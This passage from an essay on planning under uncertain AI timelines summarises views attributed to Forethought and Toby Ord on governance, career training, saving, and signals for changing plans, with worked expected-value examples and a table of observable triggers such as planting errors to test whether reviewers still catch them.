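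A country with a secure lead could slow down without being overtaken, but it could also use that lead to dominate everyone else. Forethought therefore prefers a coalition of democracies, a fully global project, or a single country in which several companies share power. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan have some influence over this now because they supply essential parts of the chip industry. New factories take years to build, so a country that wants similar bargaining power has to start long before it needs it.

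All these proposals divide the work in a similar way. People decide now how to keep a question open, and leave the answer to people who will later know more, probably with AI advising them. For example, it might be worth spending a few months to stop one company from claiming every galaxy, but it would be a mistake to spend ten years negotiating who should own each one.

### Training and careers

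Ord's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) gives a student choosing a degree a reason not to rule out long training. His median date for AI that transforms the world is 2038, with an 80 per cent chance that it comes between three and 100 years from now. He puts the chance that it arrives within five years at about one in five. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect, so he would reduce its expected value by only a fifth.

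Ord guesses that if a person's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, it would still be the best about half the time once they accounted for AI. A person's best option is often several times better than the next, so it can stay ahead even after a large discount. He thinks a PhD or a major career change can be worth the wait. But he notes that few people work on AI safety and governance now, which makes work there more valuable now than it may be later.

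Others expect the next one to four years to be decisive and think a six-year PhD makes no sense. They advise people to try many small projects, review their plans every few months and be ready to act when an opportunity appears. They point out that some people have become leading experts on a narrow policy question within a year.

The two sides disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, but the choice also depends on how much the longer training adds. Suppose a short course is worth 4 to the student if transformative AI arrives soon and 3 if it arrives later, while a PhD is worth nothing if it arrives soon and 30 if later. The PhD is the better choice unless the chance of an early arrival is above 87 per cent. If the PhD is worth only 9 in the later case, the threshold falls to 60 per cent. A student who can't say what she would do with a PhD should probably choose the course, even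 if she expects progress to be fairly slow.

This advice is mainly for people who want to influence how AI turns out. Someone who mostly wants a secure income has more reason to ask how quickly training pays for itself and whether it would be useful even if she didn't finish. An apprentice electrician earns while she learns and can do useful work in her first year, whereas a student who leaves medical school halfway can't practise. Training is also safer if it leads to work where the law requires a person or customers want one. And if she loves the subject, she may be glad to have spent years on it even if nobody ever pays her to use it.

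*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists it as a common planning mistake to choose the plan that minimises regret instead of the one with the most impact. This is good advice for a foundation, which can back 50 projects and accept that most will fail. But a person has only one career, and can reasonably accept a lower expected income to reduce the risk of ending up with nothing.

### Saving

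Ord's 2014 essay gives organisations a reason to save. Money invested at a few per cent a year above inflation can buy twice as much labour in two or three decades. Cheap machines strengthen this argument. The $150 that paid for an hour of a researcher's time in Chen and colleagues' experiment would have paid for more than 37 hours of an agent's. A foundation might therefore save money for work that agents will be able to do, and spend now on work that can't wait.

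A household has a harder choice about whether to save for retirement. People may see little point in saving if they expect machines to make everything plentiful, and none if they expect a catastrophe. But a worker whose wages collapsed would badly need her savings if her country didn't support her. Saving still means giving up spending that would benefit her in every scenario for money that would be useful only in some.

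Suppose that spending $1,000 today is worth 1 to her. She thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the same money will be worthless to her later, a 30 per cent chance that life will continue much as now and it will be worth 1.2, and a 10 per cent chance that she will lose her income and it will be worth 5. Saving it is then worth 0.36 + 0.5 = 0.86, so she should spend it. If the chance of losing her income rises to 15 per cent and the chance that the money is worthless falls to 55 per cent, saving is worth 1.11. She should then save, even though she still thinks the money will probably be useless.

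If she keeps all her savings in shares of the firm that employs her, she could lose her pay and her savings together. Shares in companies that own the machines might rise as her wages fell, which would partly insure her, though she might pick the wrong companies or pay too much for the shares. She can also keep some money easy to reach in case she needs to retrain.

### When to change plans

Ord compares the arrival of advanced AI to a walk up into a cloud. From the valley, hikers can see where the cloud begins, but as they climb they only notice the haze getting thicker. A planner who intends to change course "when AGI arrives" may have the same trouble telling whether it has. Waiting until AI has made half of all people permanently unemployable, one of Ord's examples of a transformed world, would be too late for most of the useful preparations.

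She can instead decide in advance on smaller changes that she will be able to observe, and on what to do about each.

| What she observes | What to change |
|---|---|
| Results are as good without people as with them | Move the people to other work |
| Reviewers miss more of the errors a colleague has planted to test them | Delegate less until the checks improve |
| Experts accept open-ended research that machines directed themselves | Start fewer long research projects that machines could do |
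| Employers take on far fewer trainees in an occupation | Choose shorter or broader training |
| Machines hardly get better at unaided work for two years | Start longer projects |
| Governments begin negotiating rules for AI | Bring forward legal and diplomatic work |

The first change has already happened in part of alignment research, where the agents did as well without a researcher's starting idea as with one. The third had not happened in the trial where agents wrote two papers from open questions and experts rejected both. A research director would learn more from repeating that trial with a newer model than from another high score on a test with fixed answers.

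Checking whether reviewers still catch errors matters even when everything seems to be going well. An organisation that gives more work to machines may find fewer errors because there are fewer, or because its reviewers have stopped noticing them. It can tell which by planting known errors in the work. If reviewers used to find 18 out of 20 and now find 11, then their finding no errors in the rest of the work is much weaker evidence that there are none.

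Forecasts are less useful for day-to-day decisions. Some forecasters moved their dates forward by more than a year in 2026, and a student who changed her plans after every new forecast would struggle to finish anything. If forecasts change suddenly, she has good reason to check the signs early, but evidence from her own field should usually count for more when she decides whether to switch.

Every three months, the team with the five-year project could give the machines a small piece of the remaining work and time how long it takes, including the hours people spend correcting it. If the team has three years of work left and the machines would need one, it should hand the project over. If people spend longer correcting the machines' work than they would doing it themselves, the team should carry on and test the machines again in three months.
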